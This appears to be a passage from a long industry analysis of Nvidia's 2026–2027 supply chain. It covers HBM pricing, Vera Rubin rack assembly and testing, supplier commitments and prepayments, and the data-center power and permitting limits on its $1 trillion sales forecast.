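SK Hynix's average DRAM price rose by almost 30% in the third quarter of 2026, after a similar increase in the second, according to 董. The company's operating profit reached 83.3 trillion won ($62.8 billion), or 80% of revenue, up from 11.4 trillion won a year earlier.

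In *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영"*, 박 (2026) reports that SK Hynix's finance chief said the 2027 contracts reflected the higher value of HBM4 and would narrow the profit gap between HBM and ordinary DRAM. If higher HBM prices narrow the gap, HBM must have become less profitable than ordinary DRAM. Nvidia therefore had to pay more to stop memory makers from using their wafers for other products.

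Nvidia can afford to pay more for HBM. Korean press reports in November 2025 put SK Hynix's HBM4 price at about $560 per stack, or roughly $4,500 per Rubin GPU. If that price doubled, the increase would equal about 9% of the $50,000 in revenue per GPU package implied by Nvidia's October 2025 forecast. A rack's cost is more sensitive to the price of ordinary LPDDR5X memory. Each extra dollar per gigabyte adds about $54,000 to the rack's LPDDR5X bill at the original capacity, compared with about $21,000 to its HBM bill.

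Nvidia pays the memory makers first and can then try to recover the money by raising system prices, which would increase its revenue without adding any racks. Cloud companies can pass some of the cost on to the businesses that rent their GPUs. They also buy memory directly for their other servers, and some are considering using less HBM in the AI chips they design.

Phone and PC makers are in a weaker position because memory is a large part of the cost of a cheap device and their customers are more sensitive to price. They can raise prices, install less memory or sell fewer devices. Long-term agreements could make this worse for any manufacturer without one, since it has to compete for the capacity that large buyers haven't reserved.

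## June to November 2026: rack production and Nvidia's payments to suppliers

Once Nvidia has its GPUs and memory, other companies must build them into working racks, which also requires many cheaper parts. By November 2026 Nvidia was shipping Vera Rubin racks in volume and had promised its suppliers $390 billion, more than three times as much as in April.

### What can go wrong in a rack

An assembler such as Foxconn slides the trays into the cabinet, connects power, coolant and cables, and runs the rack at full load. All 72 GPUs have to work as one computer, so a fault that would affect one ordinary server can delay an entire rack.

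A Blackwell rack has 5,184 copper cables between its GPUs and switches. Even rare faults add up across the cables, as they do across the layers of a memory stack. If each cable had a 99.99% chance of working, independently of the others, only 60% of racks would be free of faults. At 99.999%, the share would rise to 95%. Technicians have to find a bad connection first, but they can then usually fix it by reseating or replacing a part.

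Cooling and power cause other problems. Cooling a 227 kW Rubin rack requires a flow of about 5.4 liters of water per second if the water warms by 10 °C. A leaking joint can ruin expensive boards, and a blocked channel can overheat a chip. The bus bar runs at about 50 volts, so at full load it carries roughly 4,500 amperes, enough to make a poor connection dangerously hot.

Testing also limits output. If a factory has 100 test bays and each rack spends five days in one, the factory can finish 600 racks a month. If engineers need another two and a half days per rack to find faults, output drops to 400, even if every part arrives on time. Racks running at full load in all 100 bays would draw about 23 megawatts, so assemblers also need access to a lot of electricity.

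The Financial Times reported in May 2025 that overheating, coolant leaks, software bugs and bad connections between chips had disrupted production of the first Blackwell racks from late 2024 until Foxconn and other assemblers solved them. Nvidia had already fixed the Blackwell GPU itself, so more chips would not have removed the delay.

### How Vera Rubin started

Nvidia's server suppliers expected to finish the product transition in the second quarter of 2026 and to see business pick up from the third, according to *Supply chain dismisses Vera Rubin doubts, sees ramp from 3Q26* (Lee, 2026). They disagreed with some people who, by June, doubted that Vera Rubin would arrive on time.

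In mid-July, Huang promised "giant amounts" of Vera Rubin, and CoreWeave had a validated rack within a week. Nvidia's inventory rose from $25.8 billion to $31.6 billion in the quarter to 26 July as the company prepared for the launch, according to its *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*.

In August Huang said that Vera Rubin was in full production, but he had already said so at the CES trade show in January. Chips can be in full production at TSMC months before any racks leave the assembler, so shipments are better evidence of rack production than his statements.

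Nvidia said in November that volume shipments of Vera Rubin began in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, put Vera Rubin's sales for the quarter at $20 billion. Blackwood (2026), in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*, reported that racks were running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius. Nvidia called Vera Rubin's production ramp the fastest in its history but did not disclose how many racks it shipped or their average price.

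At the $50,000 per GPU implied by Nvidia's October 2025 forecast, $20 billion would pay for 400,000 GPUs, or about 5,600 racks. Rubin probably costs more. Nvidia's August estimate for a site in Ohio works out to between $100,000 and $133,000 per GPU, although that site will use later products. At $100,000 per GPU, Nvidia would have shipped about 2,800 racks.

The "fastest ramp" claim is true in dollars, since Vera Rubin brought in more than Blackwell's $11 billion in its first quarter of volume sales. But Blackwell made up about 31% of Nvidia's data-center revenue in its first quarter, compared with 19% for Vera Rubin. Vera Rubin's share was smaller because Nvidia had become a much bigger company and was still selling many Blackwell racks.

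Large cloud companies put Vera Rubin racks into production in about a month, half the time they had needed for Grace Blackwell, according to *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026). Huang had resigned on 12 November, and Kress was now interim chief executive as well as finance chief.

Rubin's simpler trays and customers' experience with Blackwell probably both helped. A faster start lets customers accept the next delivery sooner, though it doesn't give Nvidia more chips to sell.

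### The rumored Kyber delay

Kyber is the larger rack Nvidia designed for Rubin Ultra. Its NVL144 version holds 144 GPU packages, twice as many as an NVL72. In the design Nvidia showed in 2025, the compute trays stood vertically, a large circuit board replaced the cartridge of copper cables, and the rack needed about 600 kW. Assemblers would have to learn new ways to build, cool and test it.

By July 2026 there were rumors that Nvidia would delay Kyber from 2027 to 2028. Shilov noted that Huang did not address the rumors when he talked about "giant amounts" of Vera Rubin, although Nvidia said its roadmap was intact. In November Nvidia still planned to release Rubin Ultra in 2027, according to Kerravala.

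Both could be true, because the date Nvidia has confirmed is for the GPU, not the rack. Nvidia could release Rubin Ultra on time in a rack like the NVL72 and bring out Kyber a year later. The smaller Rubin Ultra designs that Nvidia reportedly tested would make this easier, because their packages appear to be about the size of ordinary Rubin's.

The $1 trillion forecast excludes Rubin Ultra, so a delay to Kyber might even help Nvidia reach it if customers bought ordinary Rubin racks while they waited.

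### Substrates, optical parts and testing

Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia described its "entire supply chain" as "challenged" on its August earnings call. Memory got most of the attention, but Nvidia was also arranging more supply of substrates, optical parts and chip testing.

The substrate under a GPU package spreads the chip's tightly spaced connections far enough apart for an ordinary circuit board. Manufacturers build it from layers of copper wiring and an insulating film called ABF. A larger package needs a larger substrate, often with more layers, so a factory can make fewer of them. High-end substrates also need a glass cloth that barely expands when heated. Nittobo of Japan makes most of this cloth, so new substrate plants will need more of it from Nittobo or a qualified rival.

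**Optical parts.** GPUs inside an NVL72 rack communicate over copper, but signals between racks usually travel as light through glass fiber. An optical engine converts electrical signals into light and back. Most data centers use plug-in modules for this conversion. Nvidia's newer network switches can have the optical engines in the same package as the switch chip. This arrangement, called co-packaged optics, uses less power because the electrical signals travel a shorter distance. If optical engines run short, customers may have trouble connecting thousands of racks, but Nvidia can still build the racks.

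**Testing.** Test companies check the dies before packaging, so that a bad die doesn't waste good memory, and check the finished GPU afterward. Their output depends on how long each test takes:

**GPUs tested per year = testers × working hours per tester ÷ hours per GPU**

If a new GPU takes 50% longer to test than the old one, the same machines can test a third fewer GPUs. Nvidia expects its total test capacity to double between 2026 and 2027, according to DoNews's *英伟达携手六大供应链伙伴扩产* (2026).

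Nvidia's spending on these parts shows that it expected them to limit production without more investment, but not that any of them held back shipments in 2026. Nvidia has not published the size of these shortages.

### How Nvidia reserves supply

Nvidia can simply order parts that are easy to get, but for scarce ones it signs agreements that reserve part of a factory's output, often for several years. It may also pay in advance so the supplier can buy equipment or construct a building. Buyers usually get a prepayment back as a discount on later purchases, but they can lose some of it if they buy less than they promised.

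The table shows how quickly Nvidia's supply commitments grew. The first figure comes from Nvidia's November 2025 commentary, carried by Boardroom Alpha, and the second from Nvidia's *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary*. The April and July figures come from the commentary for the second quarter. Shilov reported the October figure, as did Schilling in *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn*. The last column divides each total by Nvidia's cost of revenue in the quarter just ended, assuming a 75% gross margin for January.

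| Date | Supply commitments | Equivalent in quarters of costs |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October 2025 | $50.3 billion | 3.3 |
| 25 January 2026 | $95.2 billion | 5.6 |
| 26 April 2026 | $119 billion | 5.8 |
| 26 July 2026 | $279 billion | 11.6 |
| 25 October 2026 | $390 billion | 13.4 |

Memory accounted for most of the $160 billion increase between April and July. Nvidia wasn't necessarily ordering that much more hardware, because memory prices were rising quickly and it was signing longer contracts. Nvidia listed when the July commitments fell due:

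| Fiscal year | Amount due |
|---|---|
| Rest of 2027 | $92 billion |
| 2028 | $87 billion |
| 2029 | $88 billion |
| 2030 and later | $12 billion |

About $100 billion of the July total was therefore due after January 2028, too late to contribute much to a forecast that ends in December 2027.

The other $179 billion would cover Nvidia's product costs for the second half of fiscal 2027 and support about $470 billion of sales in fiscal 2028. At a 75% gross margin, Nvidia spends about 25 cents for each dollar of sales. Its sales in the second half of fiscal 2027, including the $130 billion it forecasts for the last quarter, should be about $246 billion, and the products sold should cost about $61 billion. That would leave about $31 billion of the $92 billion for parts to use later. Adding the $87 billion due in fiscal 2028 gives about $118 billion for that year's sales.

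In March, the forecast required between $415 billion and $500 billion in sales in 2027, depending on how much Nvidia sold in 2026. So by July Nvidia had promised to buy roughly enough to reach the $1 trillion. This comparison is rough because some of the money is for Rubin Ultra or for capacity in later years. The total also doesn't show whether Nvidia has the right mix of parts.

### The October and November deals

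On 21 October, at its GTC conference in Berlin, Nvidia announced expansion plans with six manufacturers. "Demand is enormous, and capacity is the bottleneck," Huang said in the announcement (translated from DoNews's Chinese version). 21世纪经济报道's *英伟达掏钱帮供应商扩产，英伟达联手六家厂商提前锁定AI产能* (2026) also reported the main payments.

Nvidia announced more agreements on 17 November. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Expands Commitments With Supply Chain Partners to Support AI Infrastructure Buildout* reproduces the press release, which adds the Taiwanese substrate maker Kinsus and gives more detail on Amkor and SPIL, a Taiwanese packaging company. The release also names Foxconn and TSMC but gives no amounts or start dates for them.

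The table combines the two announcements. The last column is an estimate based on the start dates.

| Supplier and work | Nvidia's support | When capacity arrives | Likely help before the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| King Yuan Electronics: chip testing in the United States | $1.1 billion prepayment | production in April 2027 | substantial |
| Samsung Electro-Mechanics: substrates | supply agreement, amount not disclosed | existing lines now, more by 2028 | substantial |
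| Unimicron: substrates | capacity reservation, amount not disclosed | from the second quarter of 2027, full output in mid-2028 | some |
| SPIL: optical engines | amount not disclosed | 15-fold increase by mid-2027, then double again by the end of 2028 | some, for networks |
| Kinsus: substrates | multiyear agreement, amount not disclosed | starts in the second half of 2027, full capacity in the third quarter of 2028 | little |
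| Amkor: packaging in Arizona and South Korea | nearly $3 billion, including prepayments | Korean interposer capacity more than quadruples by the end of 2028 | little |
| Ibiden: substrates | prepayment of several billion dollars | new capacity starts in the first quarter of 2028 | none |
| SPIL: advanced packaging | funding of several billion dollars | by mid-2029 | little or none |

Uko (2026), in *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity*, wrote that the October deals will add supply from 2027 through 2028. Much of it will arrive near the end of that period.

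New testing capacity should help soonest because final testing comes late in production. Besides the American site, expanded test operations in Singapore are due to begin high-volume production in February 2027. Even machines that start work in the autumn can test GPUs that Nvidia sells that year.

Substrates have to arrive a little earlier, because packagers mount the GPU modules on them before final testing. Samsung Electro-Mechanics, a new substrate supplier to Nvidia, can help immediately because it is using existing lines. Some of that output may have previously gone to other customers, so they could now receive less. Unimicron's new lines will have only about half a year to contribute and will not yet be at full output.

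SPIL's packaging project may be the most useful to Nvidia in the long run. The company will make interposers, assemble packages and test them, so it would not need TSMC to do the hardest stages first. But Nvidia expects the additional capacity by mid-2029, about a year and a half after the forecast ends.

The two deals with published amounts total about $4 billion, roughly 1% of Nvidia's supply commitments. Nvidia can easily afford to protect itself against a shortage of a cheap part. The $1.1 billion for King Yuan is less than Nvidia's average daily revenue in the October quarter.

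### What the commitments prove

A commitment is better evidence of expected demand than a speech, because Nvidia loses money if it is wrong. But the total probably exceeds what Nvidia thinks it is most likely to need. At a 75% gross margin, $1 of missing parts can cost Nvidia $3 of gross profit, while $1 of surplus parts costs it at most $1. A standard rule from inventory theory gives the best amount to order:

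**target chance of having enough = profit lost per missing unit ÷ (profit lost per missing unit + loss per unsold unit)**

For Nvidia this is 3 ÷ (3 + 1), or 75%. Nvidia should therefore order enough to meet demand in three out of four plausible scenarios, which is more than its middle forecast. The rule assumes that customers don't wait and that surplus parts are worthless. In practice many customers would wait for Nvidia, which lowers the target, and Nvidia could use some surplus parts later, which raises it.

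Commitments also give Nvidia a claim on supply ahead of later buyers. SK Hynix, for example, settled its 2027 HBM volumes with its main customers in advance, so a later rival can't get that memory simply by outbidding Nvidia. This advantage matters most for parts whose total supply is fixed for the next year.

Nvidia's payments to suppliers cannot do much to shorten the time it takes to build a plant. Nvidia announced its prepayment to Ibiden in October 2026, and the new substrate capacity will not start up until at least 14 months later. The payment may have persuaded Ibiden to build more or begin earlier, but further payments now would do little to increase supply in 2027.

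### The danger of ordering too much

Nvidia has already lost money on parts it couldn't use. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a license to export the H20 chip to China, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge that quarter for H20 inventory and purchase obligations. It recovered $180 million of this in the next quarter. In 2022 it had taken charges of about $1.3 billion, mostly because demand for gaming GPUs fell.

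The amounts at risk are now far larger. If Nvidia had to write off 10% of its $390 billion in commitments, it would lose $39 billion, about half of its operating income for the October quarter, and it could absorb that loss. Writing off half the commitments would wipe out two and a half quarters of operating income at the October rate, and a slump deep enough to cause that would also cut Nvidia's profits.

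The loss would depend on the parts and the contracts. Nvidia has said in its filings that some agreements let it cancel or postpone orders before they become firm. It might also be able to sell memory or use it in a later product. It has fewer options for a substrate made to fit Rubin, especially because it plans to replace its main product every year.

Nvidia also waited longer for customers to pay in the July quarter, an average of 60 days, up from 45, because it gave some large customers extended terms. Cash flow from operations fell by half, to $24.1 billion, and Nvidia borrowed $25 billion by selling bonds. It remains very profitable, but it has to pay suppliers early while it waits for some customers' payments.

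If customers keep their orders but ask for later delivery because their buildings aren't ready, Nvidia will still owe its suppliers for the parts.

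## Autumn 2026: power and buildings for the finished systems

Customers and their landlords provide the buildings, electricity and cooling for Vera Rubin racks, so a rack can leave the factory on time and still sit unused because the site isn't ready. Delays at these sites affect Nvidia only indirectly.

### How a late building affects Nvidia's sales

Nvidia records revenue when the buyer takes control of the product, normally at shipment or delivery. The buyer is often a server maker, so Nvidia can record a sale before the finished rack reaches a data center. A rack delivered in December 2027 counts toward the $1 trillion even if the cloud company doesn't switch it on until summer 2028.

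Storing racks is expensive, though. *GTC 2026 recap* (Lockwood, 2026) cites an estimate that a GPU's computing time loses 70% to 80% of its value in two years. If the loss is 75% and value falls by the same percentage each month, a six-month wait erases about 29% of the value. For a Rubin rack priced at $100,000 per GPU, that is about $2.1 million. A customer without a powered building therefore has reason to ask for later delivery.

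In late 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on a podcast that the company had chips in inventory that it couldn't plug in because it lacked finished buildings close to power.

CoreWeave had a similar problem at a campus in Denton, Texas. The developer, Core Scientific, had planned to start handing over space by mid-2025. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) attributes the delay to permits, bad weather, construction problems and a redesign for GB200 racks. CoreWeave cut its forecast for 2025 capital spending from at least $20 billion to between $12 billion and $14 billion. The forecast excludes equipment not yet in service, so the cut doesn't measure how much less CoreWeave bought from Nvidia.

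Nvidia's quarterly revenue roughly doubled in the year after both episodes. Late buildings hurt individual customers, but others were ready to take the chips.

### Converting $1 trillion into gigawatts

Data-center companies measure their sites in gigawatts. One gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. The conversion is:

**gigawatts needed = Nvidia's sales ÷ Nvidia's sales per gigawatt**

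Huang told Stratechery in March that a one-gigawatt site costs $50 billion to $60 billion, including about $15 billion to $17 billion for land, power and the building shell. That leaves $33 billion to $45 billion for computing, networking and storage. If Nvidia received all of it, $1 trillion of sales would require sites totaling 22 to 30 gigawatts.

Nvidia doesn't receive all of this spending, because customers buy storage and other equipment elsewhere. If Nvidia's share were 80%, the same sales would fill 28 to 38 gigawatts. But if Nvidia charged 20% more for equipment that used the same power, $1 trillion would fill only 19 to 25 gigawatts at Huang's costs.

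Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, said in October that the cost of a one-gigawatt site had risen from about $40 billion in 2024 to more than $60 billion, according to 李 in *SemiAnalysis创始人深度解析*.

Gigawatt figures for data centers can refer to IT power, which is what the computing equipment can draw, or to facility power, which also includes cooling and electrical losses. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) assumes that peak facility power is 1.2 times IT power for large cloud companies and 1.4 times for others.

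Rack prices and power ratings offer a separate check. The table uses $50,000 per Blackwell GPU, the price implied by Nvidia's October 2025 forecast, and assumes $100,000 per Rubin GPU. The higher power figures include 20% for cooling and losses. The 180 kW figure comes from Nvidia's claim about sites that use software to share out power.

| Equipment | Site power per rack | Sales per gigawatt | Gigawatts for $1 trillion |
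|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 racks | 144 kW | $25 billion | 40 |
| Rubin racks, full rated power | 272 kW | $26 billion | 38 |
| Rubin racks, shared power | 180 kW | $40 billion | 25 |

If the $1 trillion is split evenly between Blackwell and Rubin, the total comes to between 33 and 39 gigawatts. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimated that IT hardware costs $30 billion per gigawatt of server power. At that price, $1 trillion of hardware would draw 33 gigawatts before cooling, so the total would be in the same range or higher. Huang's figures therefore probably understate the electricity needed, perhaps because he was thinking of newer and more expensive systems.

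Customers have three years to find this power, and they already had much of it by late 2026. The March forecast left $415 billion to $500 billion of sales for 2027, which would need 10 to 19 gigawatts at the Rubin rates in the table.

Customers could also free up power by retiring old GPUs, but few seemed to be doing so a year earlier. Kress said in November 2025 that even GPUs Nvidia had shipped six years before were running at full utilization, according to VectorShift's transcript.

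### How much capacity is due by the end of 2027

Epoch AI uses satellite images, permits and company statements to track large AI data centers. In late November 2026 it was tracking 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, or 20.4 gigawatts of facility power. As of 3 December its database included about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%, according to its methodology. If those sites have the same share of the world's AI power, the world had roughly 34 gigawatts of IT power for AI (range 20 to 52). That total includes sites that use Google's and Amazon's own chips.

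Globaia (2026) added up Epoch AI's September records month by month. The tracked sites had 3.0 gigawatts of IT power in January 2025 and 7.5 in January 2026, and were on course to reach 19.1 in January 2027 and 31.4 in January 2028. They would add 28 gigawatts over the three years of Nvidia's forecast, and they have only about half of the world's AI computing.

Construction may be running late. The tracked sites had 15.7 gigawatts in late November, a level they should have passed in mid-October on the September schedule. Some of the six-week gap could come from revised estimates rather than construction delays.

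Most of the largest sites won't be complete before the forecast ends. Epoch AI expects only one of the five biggest planned sites in its ranking, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, to reach full size in 2027. The other four should finish in 2028, but they will open in stages and receive some racks earlier.

Forecasts of new data center capacity in 2027 differ widely. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) predicts more than 50 gigawatts worldwide. It counts 60 gigawatts under construction, including more than 24 gigawatts at 40 campuses due in 2027, most of which are more than half built. The investor Brad Gerstner called an earlier version of the forecast, 43 gigawatts, too aggressive and guessed about 25.

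Nomura, a Japanese bank, took a middle view in July. It was tracking 280 projects, about 50 of them a gigawatt or larger, and expected 32 gigawatts of new computing capacity in 2027, according to *野村反驳“半导体见顶论”* (卜, 2026).

Goldman Sachs forecast that U.S. data centers would add 13.6 gigawatts of capacity in 2026 and 36.3 in 2027, the American Public Power Association (2026) reported. Goldman found that, historically, only about 72% of data centers scheduled to open within the next four quarters had opened on time. It expected about 60% of capacity scheduled for the next year to arrive on time, and roughly 50% over two years. If the 36.3 gigawatts doesn't account for these delays, 18 to 22 would open on schedule. But Goldman's adjusted forecast for 2026 adds up to almost exactly 13.6 gigawatts, so both figures may already account for them.

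Other forecasts suggest slower growth. JLL, a property company, expects nearly 100 gigawatts of new data centers from 2026 to 2030, an average of about 20 a year. TechInsights' *Made in China, Fueled by the Gulf* (2026) forecasts just over 100 gigawatts in five years, about half of what companies have announced.

The large cloud companies publish less data than the forecasters do. According to an investor memo from Galileo Research (2026), Microsoft had about 6 gigawatts of power in spring 2026, after adding one gigawatt in a single quarter, and still expected to be short of capacity through the year. Amazon said in late 2025 that it had added 3.8 gigawatts in 12 months and expected to double its total power by the end of 2027. Amazon will use part of that power for its own chips rather than Nvidia's.

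To compare these forecasts with Nvidia's sales, suppose Nvidia's equipment fills half of the new capacity. Half is a reasonable guess because Nomura expects Nvidia to get about 55% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging in 2027, and some new data centers won't hold AI chips.

| New capacity worldwide in 2027 | Nvidia's half | Nvidia sales it could support |
|---|---|---|
| 25 GW (Gerstner) | 12.5 GW | $330–500 billion |
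| 32 GW (Nomura) | 16 GW | $420–640 billion |
| 50 GW (Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues) | 25 GW | $660 billion–$1 trillion |

Even Gerstner's 25 gigawatts could be enough for the $1 trillion forecast, but only if Rubin sites use power as efficiently as Nvidia claims. Power matters more for sales beyond the forecast. If Nvidia wanted to sell $700 billion in 2027, 25 gigawatts wouldn't be enough, and Nomura's 32 probably wouldn't be either.

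### The claim that half of new data centers are late

In February 2026 the research firm Sightline Climate reported that as many as half of the data centers due that year could be late. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported that up to 11 gigawatts had no sign of construction, even though a data center usually takes 12 to 18 months to build. TechSpot (2026) reported that about 5 of at least 16 gigawatts were under construction. According to The Register, the bank Jefferies found more under way, 12 of the 24 gigawatts scheduled for 2026 in the United States. But Jefferies also said that builders had not really started on as much as 80% of the capacity planned for 2027 and 2028.

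Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that such estimates rely too heavily on press releases. One developer announced a five-gigawatt campus in Texas with 300 megawatts due in 2026, but satellite images show no progress there. Dropping a project like this does not reduce existing data center capacity. They also say the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 gigawatts under construction.

Over six months, their own forecast for capacity at the end of 2026 changed by only about 1% for sites that large cloud companies build themselves, and by less than 5% for leased sites. A stable forecast can still be wrong, and their firm sells the data behind this one. Still, they base their count on construction at individual sites, which makes it better evidence about 2027 than lists of announcements.

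Uptime Institute is more pessimistic about long-term plans in *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026). It expects developers to build half of the proposed sites above 100 megawatts, and half of those to reach their planned power, so it concludes that only 25% of the planned power will be in use. This estimate is probably too low, because a site that falls short of its planned power can still use some of it.

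### What delays a site

A new site usually needs a grid connection first. The utility studies whether its lines and substations can carry the load, then builds whatever is missing. Knuhtsen and colleagues put the wait at seven to ten years in several metropolitan areas. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that grid problems could delay about 20% of planned data centers.

Speculative requests make the queues longer. In April 2026 the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, was assessing more than 410 gigawatts of requests from large users, nearly five times the state's record demand. Knuhtsen and colleagues regard 311 gigawatts of that total as phantom demand. Texas now requires applicants to prove they control a site and pay at least $100,000 for a study.

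Some regions also lack power stations. PJM, which runs the grid in the Mid-Atlantic and part of the Midwest, fell about 6.6 gigawatts short of its reliability target when it bought capacity for the year that starts in June 2027. Goldman expects that the Mid-Atlantic, the middle of the country and the Northwest may have to turn some data centers away. It expects fewer problems in Texas and Georgia, where companies are building many new power plants.

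Transformers also have long lead times. They reduce the high voltage of transmission lines to a level buildings can use, and a large site can't draw grid power without them. Manufacturers quote delivery times of three to five years for one small component of large transformers. Several big electrical suppliers have already sold the next three to four years of output on their main product lines. In September 2025, Hitachi Energy announced a transformer plant in Virginia that won't open until 2028.

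A company can make its own electricity with gas turbines, but these can also take years to arrive, and burning gas requires an air permit. Oracle's planned campus in southern New Mexico ran into both problems. The original plan had two gas plants, each designed to stay just under the 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year at which stricter rules apply. State officials calculated that one of them could emit up to 521 tons. The developer hadn't chosen the turbines because the choice depended on which ones it could buy.

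In April 2026 Oracle replaced the turbines with fuel cells, which turn gas into electricity without burning it. That cut the expected pollution, but the campus still needed a new gas pipeline. New Mexico refused to let the pipeline cross state land, and in May federal regulators opened a full review. Knuhtsen and colleagues pushed back their date for first power from 2027 to 2029. Oracle still promised delivery in the first half of 2027, and in November Epoch AI expected the whole campus to be finished in 2028.

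Epoch AI puts the campus at 1,750 megawatts of IT power, enough for about 7,700 Rubin racks. At $100,000 per GPU, the racks would cost about $55 billion. Only some of them would have been due in 2027, and Oracle could send them to other sites. But a few delays of this size would matter to Nvidia.

Cooling work can delay a data center after its shell is finished. In March 2025 the developer DataOne planned to complete the first 50 megawatts of a New Jersey site for the cloud company Nebius in four months. The walls went up quickly, but suppliers were late and the cooling and electrical work took much longer. By mid-December only about 25 megawatts were running, though DataOne had promised 100 by the end of the year. DataOne probably needed 10 or 11 months to complete the first 50 megawatts, which was still fast by industry standards.

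Rubin racks are harder to cool because they give off more heat. Lockwood wrote that some large cloud companies had taken extreme measures to support even the GB200 rack, which uses about half as much power as a Rubin rack.

Labor shortages affect almost every stage. Goldman named them, along with equipment shortages, as the most common cause of delay. Builders at the big OpenAI site in Abilene, Texas, have had to pay inflated wages and house workers on site.

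### Local opposition and the November 2026 elections

Residents object to data centers because of noise, water use, pollution and electricity costs. By April 2026 legislators in at least 12 states had introduced bills to pause construction, but Knuhtsen and colleagues found little effect on projects due that year. The governor of Maine, where developers had planned less than five megawatts of capacity, vetoed a statewide ban.

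Texas would be a much more serious case. Epoch AI tracks 15 large AI sites there, more than in any other state. After the November elections, Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa proposed a statewide moratorium on data centers that would reportedly exempt projects under construction, according to EconoTimes' *Nomura Sees Greater Permitting Risk for Data Center Projects Planned for 2028* (2026).

A moratorium like this could hardly affect Nvidia's forecast. Goldman says a typical data center takes 18 to 24 months to build once it has permits, or about 12 months if the owner spends heavily. A building that opens by December 2027 will almost always have its permits by the time new officials take office in January 2027. Nomura also considers projects planned for 2028 more exposed than those due in 2027.

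In *AI供應鏈2027仍有好光景 電力與監管壓力2028顯現* (30 November 2026), DIGITIMES reported that Nvidia's suppliers remained confident about 2027, partly because they expected large cloud companies to spend about $1.17 trillion that year. DIGITIMES expected pressure from power shortages and regulation to show in 2028. Customers who doubt they can get permits for 2028 might order less near the end of 2027, so politics could still have some effect before the forecast ends.

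### Ways around the grid

Companies that can't wait for a grid connection can generate power on site with turbines, piston engines or fuel cells. In 2025 Oracle arranged for 2.3 gigawatts of gas generation from VoltaGrid. That year xAI, now part of SpaceX, received a permit for 15 turbines in Memphis with a combined capacity of 247 megawatts.

Others pay a utility to build for them. Meta's campus in Louisiana will get its electricity from three new gas plants with about 2.3 gigawatts of capacity. Amazon bought a 960-megawatt campus next to a 2.5-gigawatt nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, according to Galileo Research. Using an existing plant avoids the wait for a new one but leaves less electricity for everyone else on the grid.

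A data center with flexible demand uses less grid power during the few hours a year when the grid is most strained. It can run on batteries or postpone work that isn't urgent. Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025) that US grids could supply 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new users gave up 0.25% of their yearly consumption. The estimate covers spare generating capacity but not limits on power lines, so it doesn't mean that a particular site can get a connection.

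Real-world tests have been far smaller. In 2025 the startup Emerald AI cut the power use of 256 GPUs in Phoenix by 25% for three hours. The method works best for training, because operators can slow it down without making users wait for an answer.

Experienced developers also avoid delays by ordering transformers before they have a final design, buying from Chinese manufacturers, and having factories assemble large sections of the building. Suppliers of on-site power often want 10% to 15% of the price in advance to hold a place in the queue, and small companies may not have the money.

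### Is power or chip supply the tighter limit?

Those who think power is the tighter limit point to long waits that money can't easily shorten. Yu (2026) wrote in June, in *Power, not chips, is now the binding constraint for AI data centers*, that the question was whether electricity could arrive on time and be carbon-free around the clock. Carbon-free supply matters less for Nvidia's sales, because many customers will burn gas if they have to. Huang's wish in March for faster work on land, power and buildings put him closer to this view.

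Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) argued the opposite in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* the same month. They said packaging and power had been the main problems in earlier years, but the industry had now entered a "silicon shortage phase". They expected AI to use 86% of TSMC's 3 nm wafers in 2027, up from just under 60% in 2026, which would leave few phone chips for AI to displace. By October, Eliahou Ontiveros and other colleagues of theirs thought that memory and processor wafers might become the main limit in 2027 and 2028. TSMC's cloud customers had also told Wei that they were short of silicon.

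Their best argument is that power has substitutes. A company without a grid connection can buy engines or fuel cells, or move to another state, but it can't make HBM. 李 reported that Patel named substrates as one of the most serious limits and said substrates and memory were harder to expand quickly than power.

In July, Nomura expected TSMC to package about 1.8 million CoWoS wafers in 2027. If Nvidia got 55% of them, with 12 packages per wafer and a 95% yield, it would have 11.3 million Rubin GPUs, enough for 157,000 racks. Those racks would need 28 to 43 gigawatts, while Nomura expected only 32 gigawatts of new computing capacity for all chip designers. On these numbers, TSMC could package more chips than the available power could run.

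But Nvidia can't turn all of that packaging into racks, because memory and other parts are also short. In late November Nomura forecast 75,000 NVL72 racks for 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nomura Shifts Nvidia Rubin Deliveries to 2027 as SpaceX Plans Compute Expansion* (2026). Those racks would need 14 to 20 gigawatts. Nvidia would have 16 gigawatts if it filled half of Nomura's 32 gigawatts, so the supplies of complete racks and powered buildings look similar in size for 2027.

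Parts seem to have been the tighter limit at the end of 2026. Nomura moved some deliveries from late 2026 into early 2027 and blamed poor HBM4 yields, scarce packaging and the difficulty of cooling dense Rubin systems. The first two causes are in Nvidia's supply chain, and none is a shortage of electricity.

The balance could change during 2027 because so much depends on a few customers. Nomura raised its rack forecast from 66,000 partly because SpaceX plans to expand from about 3 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2026 to more than 13 a year later. The extra 10 gigawatts could support 37,000 to 56,000 Rubin racks, at least half of Nomura's total. It is also nearly as much as Epoch AI expected all the sites it tracks to add in 2027. In August SemiAnalysis called a plan of this size real, but no company has ever added that much capacity in a year.

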